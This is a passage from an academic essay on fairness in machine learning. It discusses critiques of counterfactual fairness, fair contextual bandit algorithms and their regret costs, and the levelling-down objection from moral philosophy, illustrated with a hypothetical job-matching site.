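Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, support the third premise by arguing against modularity, the assumption that any mechanism in a causal model can be changed without changing the others. They imagine a diagram in which being Catholic causes effects such as attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility. Under modularity, all Catholics could start attending Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what "Catholic" means or its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find this absurd because such practices make up Catholicism and are not separate effects of it.

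Hu and Kohler-Hausmann take a similar view of sex in a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the difference disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual causal diagram shows department choice as an effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means socially, so they doubt that one can separate a direct effect of sex from an indirect effect through department choice.

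To support the fourth premise, they describe an admissions officer who dislikes attached earlobes. Rejecting applicants for their earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would not be wrong in the particular way that sex discrimination is, because earlobes do not affect anyone's standing in society. They argue that if sex were only a bodily trait, rejecting people for it would be no different from rejecting them for their earlobes.

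Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion after reviewing the main theories of race. People who deny that races exist cannot ask what would happen if someone's race changed. Social constructivists tie race to a history of injustice and the struggle against it, which makes it hard to vary in isolation. The remaining view, that race is a biological attribute, fits the calculation, but Kasirzadeh and Smart consider it scientifically outdated. They add that a counterfactual also requires choosing which hypothetical worlds are similar enough to the actual one, and people in different social positions may choose differently.

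The first premise does not describe every counterfactual test. Kusner and colleagues, like Gao and Feng, let everything the attribute affects change with it, so they do not compare a woman with a man who has lived the same life. But their models still separate sex from its effects, so the third premise is a problem for them too.

It is unclear how far that premise extends. A general pattern of women giving up work to raise children may well be part of what it means to be a woman in some societies, but a two-year career break on one user's profile is a fact about that user. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can imagine changing such features for individuals. They reply that causal diagrams are supposed to describe general relations in society, and they leave open how to decide which features help make up a category.

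Even if the objection succeeds, the site can still compute F's total gap of 0.11 without imagining anyone with a different sex, because the gap is the difference between the men's and women's averages. It can also find F's direct effect of 0.02 by comparing men and women with the same work history. But the objection could undermine the reason for excusing the other 0.09, because that reason treats work history as separate from sex. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) similarly criticises path-specific methods for still switching race at the top of a diagram and following the effects down.

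### Changing perceptions, or stating the assumptions

Some statisticians respond by changing how a decision-maker perceives a person's race instead of changing the person's race. Kohler-Hausmann credits the most careful version to James Greiner and Donald Rubin. In résumé studies, for example, researchers send employers identical applications under names such as Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington and compare the responses. Names are easy to change, and because applicants acquired their education and experience before the employer saw the name, researchers can hold these fixed without removing part of the effect they want to measure.

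Kohler-Hausmann agrees that such studies can provide evidence of discrimination but denies that they isolate the effect of race. An employer may interpret the same qualification differently depending on the name above it, so the two applications may not be equivalent to the employer. She thinks the results are persuasive because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response. Kasirzadeh and Smart also reject the perception strategy, since people perceive race differently. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question the common practice of equating the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. These criticisms concern what the studies measure and do not undermine the finding that the response depended on the name, which is already a reason for an applicant to complain.

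Changing perceptions is useful for only some questions about arms. The job site can change the sex recorded on a profile, run the algorithm again and check whether the ranking changes. This test would not reveal F's indirect effect, because the work history on the profile stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann argues more generally that the method excludes by definition any disadvantage that arose before the encounter, so researchers who use it settle a moral question about responsibility through the design of their study.

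Another response is to treat the causal model as an explicit assumption that others can challenge. The critics partly agree. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state their theories of the social world, but think these should include diagrams of what makes up a category as well as causal diagrams. Kasirzadeh and Smart list ten things for designers to make explicit, including which theory of race they adopt, whom they consulted about it and what they lose by turning race into a variable. Silva is less patient with the critics, and in a footnote he calls it a "zombie" argument to say that because race is complex, no aspect of it can be a cause.

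If sex and work history are inseparable, a causal model that treats them as separate is wrong, even if it states that assumption openly. But operators who avoid causal models face a similar problem, because any comparison between groups requires deciding what to hold fixed. An explicit model at least lets critics see what the operator decided.

### The dispute over demographic parity

Lucas Rosenblatt and R. Teal Witter raise a different doubt in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*. If the two standards are effectively the same, there is little reason to build a causal model. Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity when there is no confounding, and they prove a kind of converse. Any predictor that satisfies parity can be made counterfactually fair by a trivial modification, which is to treat its output as the background variable U and then predict U. Parity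 makes this U independent of the attribute, and in the new model changing the attribute does not change U.

Silva replies that calling a number a background variable does not make it a cause of anything. In a simple case of his counterexample, X₀ is the test score a person would get as a member of group 0, and X₁ is the score the same person would get as a member of group 1. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is ρ, and group membership is independent of both. A predictor that outputs the observed score satisfies parity, because scores have the same distribution in each group.

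If someone in group 0 who scored 2 had been a member of group 1, their score would have had mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ². If ρ is 1, it would have been 2 again, and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ is 0, their actual score carries no information about the score they would have had in group 1, and the prediction could have been very different. No experiment can reveal ρ, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups.

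The counterexample does not refute the mathematics of the trivial modification. Rosenblatt and Witter start with a predictor and then, as they acknowledge, build a causal model of their choice. Silva holds the facts about people fixed and asks whether the predictor is fair given those facts. Someone who wants to know whether they would have been treated differently needs an answer to Silva's question, because they cannot find out from a model invented to make the predictor fair.

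Rosenblatt and Witter also have a practical argument. On several datasets, two simple methods for achieving parity did better than three existing counterfactual algorithms on fairness, accuracy and efficiency. Silva objects that they implemented one of the three by just removing the sensitive attributes from the inputs, the approach counterfactual fairness was meant to replace.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* uses a model without confounding. In that model, Berkeley's nine-percentage-point difference counts against the university under the 2017 definition, even though it vanishes within departments, because the definition includes the indirect effect through department choice. Anyone who wants to clear the university on causal grounds has to argue that this path is legitimate.

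For bandits, the unknown correlation matters only when a constraint concerns individuals. Gao and Feng's gap depends on the average reward under each value of the attribute, and the correlation doesn't change those averages. A limit on how much each user would gain or lose depends on the correlation, so a learner may only be able to bound that amount.

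## When the best arm is also fair

If the best arm already meets the fairness criterion, requiring fairness doesn't reduce the reward. Some criteria are defined so that the best arm always meets them. Under a counterfactual criterion, whether it does depends mainly on whether one group gains much more from the best arm than the other does.

### Never favouring a worse applicant

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, consider a lender who receives one loan applicant from each of K populations in every round and can lend to only one of them. The arms are the applicants, and an arm's expected reward is the applicant's expected repayment. The lender may give one applicant a better chance of the loan than another only if that applicant's expected reward is higher. This rule is known as meritocratic fairness. If π_t(i) is the probability that the lender picks arm i in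 round t and f_i is the arm's expected reward, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following must hold for every pair of arms in every round:

$$\pi_t(i) > \pi_t(j) \quad \text{only if} \quad f_i > f_j.$$

A lender who knew all the expected rewards could pick the best applicant every time, choose at random in case of a tie, and never break the rule. The rule therefore restricts the lender only while they are still learning which arm is best. The UCB method from the first part of this account plays the arm with the highest plausible reward, and an arm can have a high plausible reward just because the lender has little data about it, so UCB can favour a worse applicant.

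To avoid this, a fair learner must treat two arms alike until it has enough evidence to rank them. Suppose the lender's confidence intervals are 0.60 to 0.80 for arm 1, 0.50 to 0.65 for arm 2 and 0.40 to 0.55 for arm 3. Arms 1 and 2 might be equally good, so they must have the same chance of being picked. The same goes for arms 2 and 3. All three must therefore have the same chance, even though the lender can be confident that arm 1 is better than arm 3. Joseph and colleagues call such arms "chained". Their algorithm picks at random among the arms chained to the one with the highest upper limit, and permanently drops the others.

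Long chains make learning slow. Ignoring logarithms, the algorithm's regret grows as √(K³T), compared with √(KT) for UCB. The average loss per round therefore becomes small only after about K³ rounds, instead of about K. With ten populations, that is 1,000 rounds instead of 10, up to constants.

No fair algorithm can avoid the K³ dependence on the number of arms, K. In the proof, arm i has an expected reward of either 1/3 + i/(3K) or 1/3 + (i + 1)/(3K), with equal probability. Neighbouring arms are therefore equally good a quarter of the time, and a fair algorithm must treat them alike until it can rule this out. Distinguishing two values that differ by 1/(3K) takes about K² observations of an arm. Because this applies to every neighbouring pair, the algorithm must play all K arms equally often until then, so it needs about K³ rounds to observe each arm that often. During those rounds its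 average reward is about 1/2, while the best arm's is at least 2/3.

### Knowing what one knows

The delay can be much longer when the lender has to learn how applicants' features predict repayment. Joseph and colleagues show that the length of the delay depends on how hard the problem is in the "knows what it knows" (KWIK) model of learning. For each new case, a KWIK learner must either predict to within a set margin of error or output "I don't know". A good learner outputs "I don't know" only a limited number of times, whatever cases it receives.

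Each kind of learner can be built from the other. To lend fairly with KWIK learners, the lender gives each population its own learner. If any learner outputs "I don't know", the lender chooses at random among all the applicants. Otherwise the lender compares the predictions using chains, as before.

In the construction in the other direction, the experimenter pairs a real applicant with an imaginary one and raises the imaginary applicant's quality step by step. A fair algorithm can favour one applicant over the other only if that applicant is better, so the point where it switches from the real applicant to the imaginary one shows the real applicant's quality. If the algorithm treats the two alike over several steps, the construction outputs "I don't know".

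When repayment is a linear function of the features, KWIK learners exist, and a fair lender built from one has regret that grows roughly as T^(4/5) and only polynomially with the number of features.

The result is very different when an applicant repays only if they have every one of some unknown set of features, such as a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default. An unconstrained lender can first assume that all d features are necessary and lend to anyone who has them all. If nobody does, the lender picks an applicant at random and, if that applicant repays, crosses off the features they lacked. With K populations, the total regret is at most of the order of K² × d. But this lender is unfair to applicants who would certainly repay and lack only an irrelevant feature. For fair algorithms, the worst-case regret is at least of the order of 2^d. With two populations and 20 features,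 the bounds are 80 for the unconstrained lender and about a million for a fair one, up to constants.

These are worst cases, in which an adversary may choose the applicants. In *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, Zhang and Wang (2026) show that fairness adds much less regret when contexts arrive at random, near-ties between arms are rare, and each arm is clearly the best in a reasonable share of contexts. Their fairness requirement is stricter in one way, because it covers every context that could arise, not only those that do. Yet for linear rewards, worst-case regret rises only from order log T to order (log T)². For T = 10,000 rounds, these are about 9 and 85 before constants.

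The extra logarithm arises because the learner must treat arms alike if they seem closer than the error in its estimates, which is about √(log T / t) in round t. The probability that a context has arms this close is also about √(log T / t), as is the loss from choosing the worse arm in such a context. The expected loss in round t is the product of the two, about log T / t, which adds up to about (log T)² over T rounds. Zhang and Wang prove that no algorithm meeting their requirement can improve on this rate.

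Low regret is poor evidence of fairness. Suppose two sellers on a platform are equally good and one buys fake clicks. The platform may then show that seller far more often without losing any reward. An attacker whose total manipulation hardly grows with the number of rounds, T, can cause unfair treatment in a constant share of all rounds without changing the rate at which regret grows.

### Merit within a group

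Meritocratic fairness assumes that the reward is a good measure of merit. In *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022) doubt that it always is. A university that compares researchers by citations will favour disciplines in which everybody cites more, and an employer may see lower performance from a group that had less money for training. Their fair policy picks the candidate who ranks highest within their own group. A candidate who is better than 90% of their group is chosen over one who is better than 80% of another group, whatever their rewards.

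Ranking candidates within their own groups brings back the conflict with reward. Suppose each round offers one candidate from each of two groups, and that rewards are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 in one group and between 0 and 0.5 in the other. An employer who maximises reward always picks from the higher-reward group and earns 0.75 on average. Ranking within groups selects each group half the time. The chosen candidate is on average two thirds of the way up their group's ranking, so the employer earns 0.25 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.58. The employer keeps losing about 0.17 per round, however much it learns. Grazzi and colleagues prove that, for two independent groups, ordinary regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, whenever the groups' reward distributions differ. If the distributions are the same, fairness and reward maximisation agree.

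The choice between this rule and that of Joseph and colleagues depends on why the groups' rewards differ. If the difference comes from incomparable scales, as with citations, the lost "reward" was never worth much. If the group with lower rewards produces less because of past injustice, the employer loses real output, and a defender of this rule has to argue that the employer should bear that loss.

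### Fairness to the arms and to the people they serve

A lender's arms are people with an interest in being chosen, while the job site's arms are ranking algorithms, which have no such interest. Meritocratic fairness would let the site run algorithm A for everyone because A has the highest expected reward, even though women do much worse than men under A, since the rule compares algorithms and not customers. Gao and Feng want to protect the customers, so they need a different criterion.

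Many platforms have people on both sides, such as a video site that allocates attention among creators and serves viewers. Zhang and Wang's guarantee protects the creators, and they explicitly distinguish it from fairness to groups of users. A site could show every creator's videos strictly on merit and still serve one group of viewers badly.

The same distinction applies to rules that give each arm a minimum share of rounds. *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019) requires the learner to keep each arm's share above a preset fraction at all times. *Combinatorial Sleeping Bandits with Fairness Constraints* (2019) uses a "debt" to each arm for a similar purpose. The debt rises by the arm's minimum share each round and falls by one when the learner selects the arm.

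Playing only the best arm is unfair under such a rule. If the job site had to run B and C for 10% of rounds each and ran A for the rest, its expected reward would fall from 0.775 to 0.732. But the rule makes learning easy, because an arm with a guaranteed share gets far more plays than UCB would need to judge it. When Patil and colleagues' algorithm uses a version of UCB, its regret relative to the best policy that respects the shares stops growing once T is large enough. A minimum share makes sense if the arms are creators or workers who need exposure, but if they are algorithms, it could force the site to keep running D, under which only 35% of women find a job.

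### When every arm has the same gap

The best arm may be unfair under a counterfactual criterion, but the criterion never excludes that arm alone if the arm and the sensitive attribute affect the reward additively.

Let u stand for everything about a person that the attribute does not influence, and let μᵢ(s, u) be the expected reward from arm i for a person with attribute s and background u. The effects are additive if

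$$\mu_i(s,u) = g_i(u) + h(s,u),$$

so that one term depends on the arm and another on the attribute, but no term depends on both. Gao and Feng's gap for people whose attribute is s is then

$$\zeta_i^{s',s} = \mathbb{E}[\mu_i(s',U) - \mu_i(s,U) \mid S=s] = \mathbb{E}[h(s',U) - h(s,U) \mid S=s].$$

The term gᵢ(U) cancels, and the remaining terms do not depend on i. Choosing an arm also does not change who the users are, so the average is over the same people for every arm and every arm has the same gap. If that gap is within the tolerance, all the arms are fair and the best arm is also the best fair arm. Otherwise, no arm is fair.

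Suppose employers reply to men slightly more often whichever algorithm the site runs, so that men's rewards are always 0.04 higher than women's. An improvement to B that adds 0.10 for everyone would raise men's rewards from 0.64 to 0.74 and women's from 0.60 to 0.70, leaving the gap at 0.04. The site can adopt the improvement if the tolerance is 0.05, but neither version passes if it is 0.03.

If one arm has to serve everyone, a real conflict therefore requires an interaction: the benefit of switching arms must differ between the groups. When nothing influences the attribute and there is no confounding, the size of the interaction can be read off the group averages. For arms i and j,

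$$\text{gap}_i - \text{gap}_j = (\text{men's gain from } j \text{ to } i) - (\text{women's gain from } j \text{ to } i),$$

where each gap is men's average minus women's. Switching from B to A raises men's reward by 0.26 and women's by 0.05. The difference, 0.21, is exactly how much A's gap of 0.25 exceeds B's gap of 0.04.

An interaction is necessary for reward and fairness to conflict, but it does not always make them do so. If a new algorithm gave men 0.72 and women 0.71, it would improve on B by 0.08 for men and 0.11 for women. The interaction would shrink the gap between men and women from 0.04 to 0.01, so the arm with the higher reward would also be the fairer one.

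Whether the arms are additive depends on which effects of the attribute are included. In the earlier example of F and G, the arms are almost additive among people with the same work history, so both pass. F fails when the full effect of sex is included, because the interaction between sex and algorithm runs almost entirely through work history and the arms are no longer close to additive.

Whether the best arm is fair also depends on whether the gap between groups is measured as a difference or a ratio. Gao and Feng's main reward is revenue. Suppose men spend 20% more than women under any algorithm. One algorithm earns 1.00 from the average woman and 1.20 from the average man, and a better one earns 1.50 and 1.80. The better algorithm doesn't favour men, since it raises revenue from both groups by 50%, but the difference grows from 0.20 to 0.30 and it fails at a tolerance of 0.25. When effects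 multiply in this way, the arm with the highest revenue always has the largest difference. An operator who disagrees with this result could limit the ratio of the groups' rewards instead.

Probabilities have a similar problem. The bandits that Chen and colleagues and Huh and colleagues study have logistic rewards, in which effects add up on the scale of log-odds. Suppose being a man adds 1 to the log-odds of success under every arm. The gap is then small when success is very rare or almost certain, and largest in between:

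| Arm | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low success | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Low success | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Medium success | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| High success | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

If the site chooses between the two weakest arms, the better one has the larger gap and fails at a tolerance of 0.10. If it chooses between the two strongest, the better one has the smaller gap and is the only one of the two that passes. So the same effect of sex can make reward and fairness conflict for rare events, such as clicks on advertisements, and agree for common ones.

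### Different arms for different groups

An operator who may use the attribute can often lose less reward. On the job site, running B for men and A for women gives them 0.64 and 0.65, which raises the overall average to 0.645, compared with 0.62 when B serves everyone. The site can do better by giving a randomly chosen 23% of men algorithm A instead. Men then average 0.70, the gap reaches the limit of 0.05, and the overall average rises to 0.675. Under Gao and Feng's definition, this reduces the price of fairness from 0.155 to 0.10.

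But these rules depend on sex, so they fail Kusner and colleagues' decision fairness criterion. A man who gets B has an obvious complaint, since the site withholds the algorithm that would work best for him only because it would benefit him too much.

The policy with the highest reward can also be fair. Suppose one drug cures 80% of men and 50% of women, another cures 50% of men and 80% of women, and a clinic treats equal numbers of each. If the clinic has to give everybody the same drug, it cures 65% of patients, with a gap of 30 percentage points between men and women. If it gives each patient the drug that works better for their sex, it cures 80% of both groups, so the policy with the highest reward also has equal outcomes. Only a ban on using sex would rule this policy out, and most people would probably think such a ban misguided here.

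More generally, letting the groups have different arms removes the conflict if the best result available to each group is about the same. The clinic meets this condition, but the job site does not, because the best algorithm for men is D, at 0.95, and the best for women is A, at only 0.65.

Definitions that hold the decision fixed lead to a different conclusion about the clinic. Huang and colleagues would ask how a man would have done on the same drug had he been a woman, and the answer is 50% instead of 80%. By that standard, neither drug is fair to anyone at a tolerance of 0.05, even though the clinic does the best it can for every patient. This seems to me a weakness of holding the decision fixed when the operator chooses it to suit the person.

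### When the recorded reward is wrong

Measuring the reward badly can make the best arm look unfair or an unfair arm look best. Suppose the job site counts clicks as successes, and D's layout causes men to click by accident. If the true success rate for men is 0.85 instead of the recorded 0.95, D's true average is 0.60, below B's 0.62. Among B, C and D, the fair arm is then also the best. A platform that counts only this month's revenue makes a related mistake if badly served users later leave.

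This explanation is most plausible when fairness appears to sacrifice little reward. A's average would fall to B's only if the site were overstating men's success under A by 0.31, and a few accidental clicks would not explain an error that large.

Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2019) build a learner around this idea in *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection*. The arms are again applicants. A lender sees a down payment soon after making a loan, but cares about the final repayment, which may take years. The recorded reward is the true reward plus a bias that depends on the applicant's group and features. The learner estimates an average reward function for each group and corrects the recorded rewards by the difference between them. For instance, if the groups' recorded averages are 0.50 and 0.60, an applicant from the lower group who scores 0.62 counts as 0.72 and beats an applicant from the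 other group who scores 0.68.

In simulations with ten arms, half of them from the group that the bias affected, the learner chose that group about half the time once it had finished exploring. Its loss in true reward was comparable to a standard learner's loss in recorded reward. The researchers could measure only recorded reward in their two real datasets, on household incomes in the Philippines and risk scores for US defendants, so these tests show that the correction changes who gets selected but not that it finds better applicants.

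The argument assumes that the groups have the same average true reward. The lender's early records cannot test this, because a bias of 0.10 and a real difference of 0.10 produce the same down payments. If the difference is real, the correction makes the lender choose worse applicants, and the conflict between fairness and reward remains. For loans, final repayments would eventually show whether the assumption is true, so a lender who relies on it has good reason to check them.

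Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, study how much such a bias slows learning. In their model, the true reward is a linear function of a candidate's features, and the recorded evaluation is biased in a way that depends on the sensitive attribute. Their algorithm's worst-case regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), and for some sets of candidates no algorithm can do noticeably better. Ignoring constants, this is about 460 for 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 for the square-root rate common in unbiased problems. In other cases the biased problem is no harder than the unbiased one. So even when the true reward favours the fair choice, a learner can need many rounds to discover this.

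Mismeasurement also matters outside bandits. COMPAS scores defendants' risk of committing further crimes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) disputes the common worry that making the tool fairer would lead courts to release more dangerous people. Because COMPAS relies on imprecise variables, a drop in its measured accuracy may not make it less accurate about what the court wants to know. This is a reason to distrust the measured loss, but imprecise data could also hide a real loss, so each case needs its own evidence.

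### The loss from perfectly fair predictions

For predictions, there is an exact formula for the reward that counterfactual fairness costs. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, assume that the background U is independent of the attribute A and that a person's observed traits and attribute together determine U. They then compare the best possible predictor with the best one that gives everyone the same prediction whatever their attribute. With squared error as the measure, the unavoidable loss is

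$$\sigma_A^2 \; \mathbb{E}_U\!\left[\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid U, A=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid U, A=0]\big)^2\right],$$

where σ_A² is the variance of the attribute, equal to p(1 − p) if a share p of people have A = 1. For classification with the usual logarithmic loss, the cost is the information that A provides about Y once U is known. Both are zero if the attribute has no effect on the outcome for people with the same background.

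In the insurance example from the first part, if a driver's accident rate is Y = U, race has no effect on accidents, and predicting U is both fair and optimal. Suppose instead that race does affect recorded accidents, perhaps because police record more of them for one group, so that Y = U + 0.5A. If the groups are equally large, the loss is 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.0625.

The best fair predictor averages the best prediction for the person as they are and the best prediction for the same person in the other group, weighted by the groups' sizes. Here it is U + 0.25, which is 0.25 too low for one group and 0.25 too high for the other. If only 10% of drivers have A = 1, the best fair prediction is U + 0.05. The average loss then falls to 0.0225, even though the error rises to 0.45 for the minority, compared with 0.05 for everyone else.

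Fairness reduces accuracy in this example even though the attribute's effect is additive, because a fair predictor has to leave that effect out. This is consistent with the result about arms. Choosing an arm does not require reporting the effect, and if the effect is the same under every arm, it does not change which arm is best.

Zhou and colleagues tested their predictor on simulated data that satisfied their assumptions, and it had the lowest error of the perfectly fair methods. The formula assumes that the designer knows each person's counterfactual traits exactly. If the estimates are off by at most ε, and the predictor changes by at most L for each unit of change in the traits, the average difference between a person's two predictions is at most L × ε. The prediction is then only approximately fair, and how close it comes to being fair depends on a causal model that the designer may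 be unable to check.

### How large the cost is in practice

In theory, fairness can reduce reward by any amount, so evidence from real applications is valuable. The best-known finding of a small loss comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), whose *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* looked at four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or places. One offered mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas. The others concerned housing inspections in San José, school dropouts in El Salvador and classroom projects seeking donations in the United States.

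The researchers measured fairness by whether each group had the same recall, the share of people in need whom the programme reached. They measured accuracy by precision, the share of people selected who were in need. Before any correction, recall differed widely between groups. In the jail programme, it was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. The researchers then set a separate cut-off score for each group to equalise recall. On later data, these cut-offs made recall much more equal and changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

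Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that this is because, when a programme can select only a few people, those just above and just below the cut-off are all likely to be in need. If the jail programme replaced 30 people who each had a 50% risk with 30 people from another group who each had a 47% risk, it would on average reach about one fewer person in need out of 500. The loss could be larger for a programme with room for many more people, or if the model predicted much less well for one group.

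This finding does not carry over directly to the best fair arm. Separate cut-offs violate decision fairness because two people with the same score can get different decisions based on their race. Equal recall is also not the same as a small counterfactual gap. The mechanism is still relevant, because an operator who can adjust a decision gradually gives up only the least valuable part of it, whereas a job site that must choose one ready-made algorithm for everyone has to switch entirely from A to B.

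More recent results are mixed. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) adjusted the outputs of trained models in eight evaluations and could calculate the change in accuracy for five. It measured unfairness as the difference between groups in the rate of favourable decisions. In one evaluation, FairGround, three types of model all reduced this difference by 96% to 97%, but one lost 0.159 in accuracy, another 0.148 and the third only 0.010. On the COMPAS data and one other dataset, the loss was at most 0.035, and one model became slightly more accurate. On a dataset about students, one model lost 0.076 and the difference between groups grew. Part of these losses came from a change in what the models were optimising, so they overstate or understate the effect of fairness alone. Even so, the wide range within a single evaluation suggests that an operator should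 try several models before concluding that fairness requires a large loss of accuracy.

It may also help to look for options not yet on the list. According to *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, equal accuracy requires making things worse for the better-served groups only if nothing can improve accuracy for the worst-served one. Other researchers have improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or correcting biases in existing data. The job site could likewise find out why A works less well for women. A version that gave men 0.90 and women 0.86 would be both the best arm and a fair one.

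*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that even when a perfect predictor exists, every learning algorithm faces some situation in which the expected disparity for a small group is at least 1/4, because a limited sample contains too few of the group's members. As with the loan applicants of Joseph and colleagues, the choice that maximises reward can also be fair, but the two goals can still conflict while the decision-maker is learning which choice that is.

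## Objections that the constraint makes people worse off

The price of fairness measures how much average reward an operator gives up, but not who loses it. The job site's tolerance of 0.05 rules out algorithm A, which succeeds for 90% of men and 65% of women. The best fair arm is then B, which succeeds for 64% of men and 60% of women. Both groups do worse under B, including the women the constraint was meant to help, an outcome philosophers call levelling down.

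### The levelling down objection

Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, describes the objection as a problem for "telic" egalitarians, who believe it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. Suppose a natural disaster removes the inequality by destroying the extra resources of the better off, and leaves everybody else as they were. Telic egalitarians must accept that this is in one way an improvement, although it harmed some people and helped nobody. They must also accept that blinding the sighted would be in one way an improvement, even if it did nothing for the blind.

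Applied to the job site, the objection runs as follows:

1. Both women and men do better under A than under B.
2. If a choice is worse for some people and better for nobody, greater equality cannot justify it.
3. The constraint requires the site to choose B over A.
4. So the constraint requires a choice that greater equality cannot justify.

The second premise is weaker than the claim Parfit discusses. He distinguishes strong egalitarians, who think inequality can make an outcome worse overall even when everybody is better off, from moderates, who think the benefits always outweigh the inequality in such cases. To refute the moderates, a critic must show that equality achieved by levelling down has no value at all. Parfit (2012) adds that moderates cannot answer the objection just by opposing levelling down overall, because a moral theory can also be wrong about which facts count in favour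 of an outcome.

A critic of the constraint can make a more modest objection, that a fixed tolerance excludes A however much both groups would gain from it. If A succeeded for 99% of men and 90% of women, its gap would be 0.09 and the site would still have to run B. Only a strong egalitarian would accept that result on grounds of equality alone.

The first premise concerns averages. Under A, 35% of women find no job, and some of them might have found one under B, so switching to B could help some individuals while harming a larger number. If nothing about the users predicts which algorithm would suit them, A still gives each of them a better chance of finding a job, and the critic can restate the objection in terms of chances.

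### What equality might be worth

Parfit thinks the objection has great force but is not decisive. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin argues that much of its force comes from the principle that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. He calls this principle the Slogan, and thinks it conflicts with common beliefs about justice, even though it sounds obvious. For example, he thinks a world in which decent citizens and vicious thugs all lead great lives is less just than one in which the citizens live well and the thugs live poorly, although nobody is better off in the second world.

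If the Slogan is false, unfairness can be bad without being bad for anyone. Temkin therefore accepts that a world where everybody is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some people are. He doesn't want to blind anybody, because he thinks equality matters but isn't all that matters.

Some people respond to the objection by giving up equality for what Parfit calls the Priority View, on which benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. He compares this to breathing at high altitude, which would be just as hard if nobody lived lower down. The Priority View gives no reason to level down, since doing so benefits nobody. But Temkin, following Ingmar Persson, points out that it also departs from the thinking behind the Slogan. Supporters of the Priority View think an outcome is better if a benefit goes to a worse-off person rather than a better-off one, even though the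 total benefit is the same.

John Broome's 1990 essay *Fairness* gives a different account. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that it starts from claims, which are duties owed to a particular person, such as a sick person's claim to see a doctor. Claims should be satisfied, and they should be satisfied in proportion to their strength, but fairness concerns only the second requirement. If two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, giving it to neither is therefore perfectly fair. A lottery is the next fairest option, since it gives them equal chances but an unequal result.

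Fairness in this sense is one moral reason among several. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) considers someone who can save either five people or one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose, but that the rescuer should save the five without tossing it, because the greater good overrides fairness.

If the job site's users have equal claims to its help, A does wrong women, and its higher average does not erase that wrong. But on that view C, which succeeds for half of each group, would be fairer than B, and an algorithm that helped nobody would be as fair as C. Someone who agreed with Broome would have to weigh A's unfairness against the 155 additional users it helps in every 1,000, and could easily decide to run A, as could someone who agreed with Temkin. Both philosophers give the site a reason to care about the gap, but not one that always outweighs helping more users.

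"Deontic" egalitarians, who think equality matters because of how people ought to treat each other, would not necessarily choose B either. As Parfit notes, they can hold that the worse off have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but not to have others brought down.

The best defence of choosing B probably rests on effects the reward leaves out. Parfit mentions that inequality can cause conflict, damage people's self-respect and put some people in the power of others. If men's greater success on the site later gave them control over hiring, women could lose more than the five percentage points they gain from A. The site would need evidence for this claim.

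### When the reward belongs to the firm

The objection also depends on the reward being good for the people who use the system. In Gao and Feng's main example, the reward is the platform's revenue. If the figures for A and B were revenue per customer, choosing B would cost the platform money but might not harm customers, and might even help them if A earned more by steering them towards expensive products. The dispute would then be about how much profit the platform should give up.

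*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) separates the decision-maker's benefit from the benefit to the people affected, and measures fairness by how the latter is distributed. An operator that records only revenue cannot tell whether a constraint makes its customers more equal only by making some of them worse off, without helping the rest.

A firm's costs can still harm its users. As part of a legal settlement, Meta introduced a system to deliver certain advertisements more equally across groups. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the disparities that the settlement measured but also raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer advertisements for opportunities such as jobs and housing. The settlement did not require Meta to maintain the total number of views.

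### Levelling down in machine learning

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is common in their field. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than white patients. Suppose it catches 60 of every 100 future cases among Black patients and 80 of every 100 among white patients. The hospital reclassifies borderline Black patients as high risk, which raises the number caught among Black patients to 70 but also causes unnecessary scans. It then decides that any further change would cause too many false alarms.

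The hospital can close the remaining gap of 10 cases by reclassifying borderline white patients as low risk. This second step makes the system miss 10 more of every 100 cancers in white patients and doesn't benefit any Black patient.

Such steps occur because a parity rule requires the groups' rates to match but does not specify at what level. Developers then look for the most accurate system that satisfies the rule. Accuracy falls least when they change the predictions about which the system is least confident, and both groups contain such cases. The most accurate way to make the rates equal is therefore usually to raise one group's rate and lower the other's.

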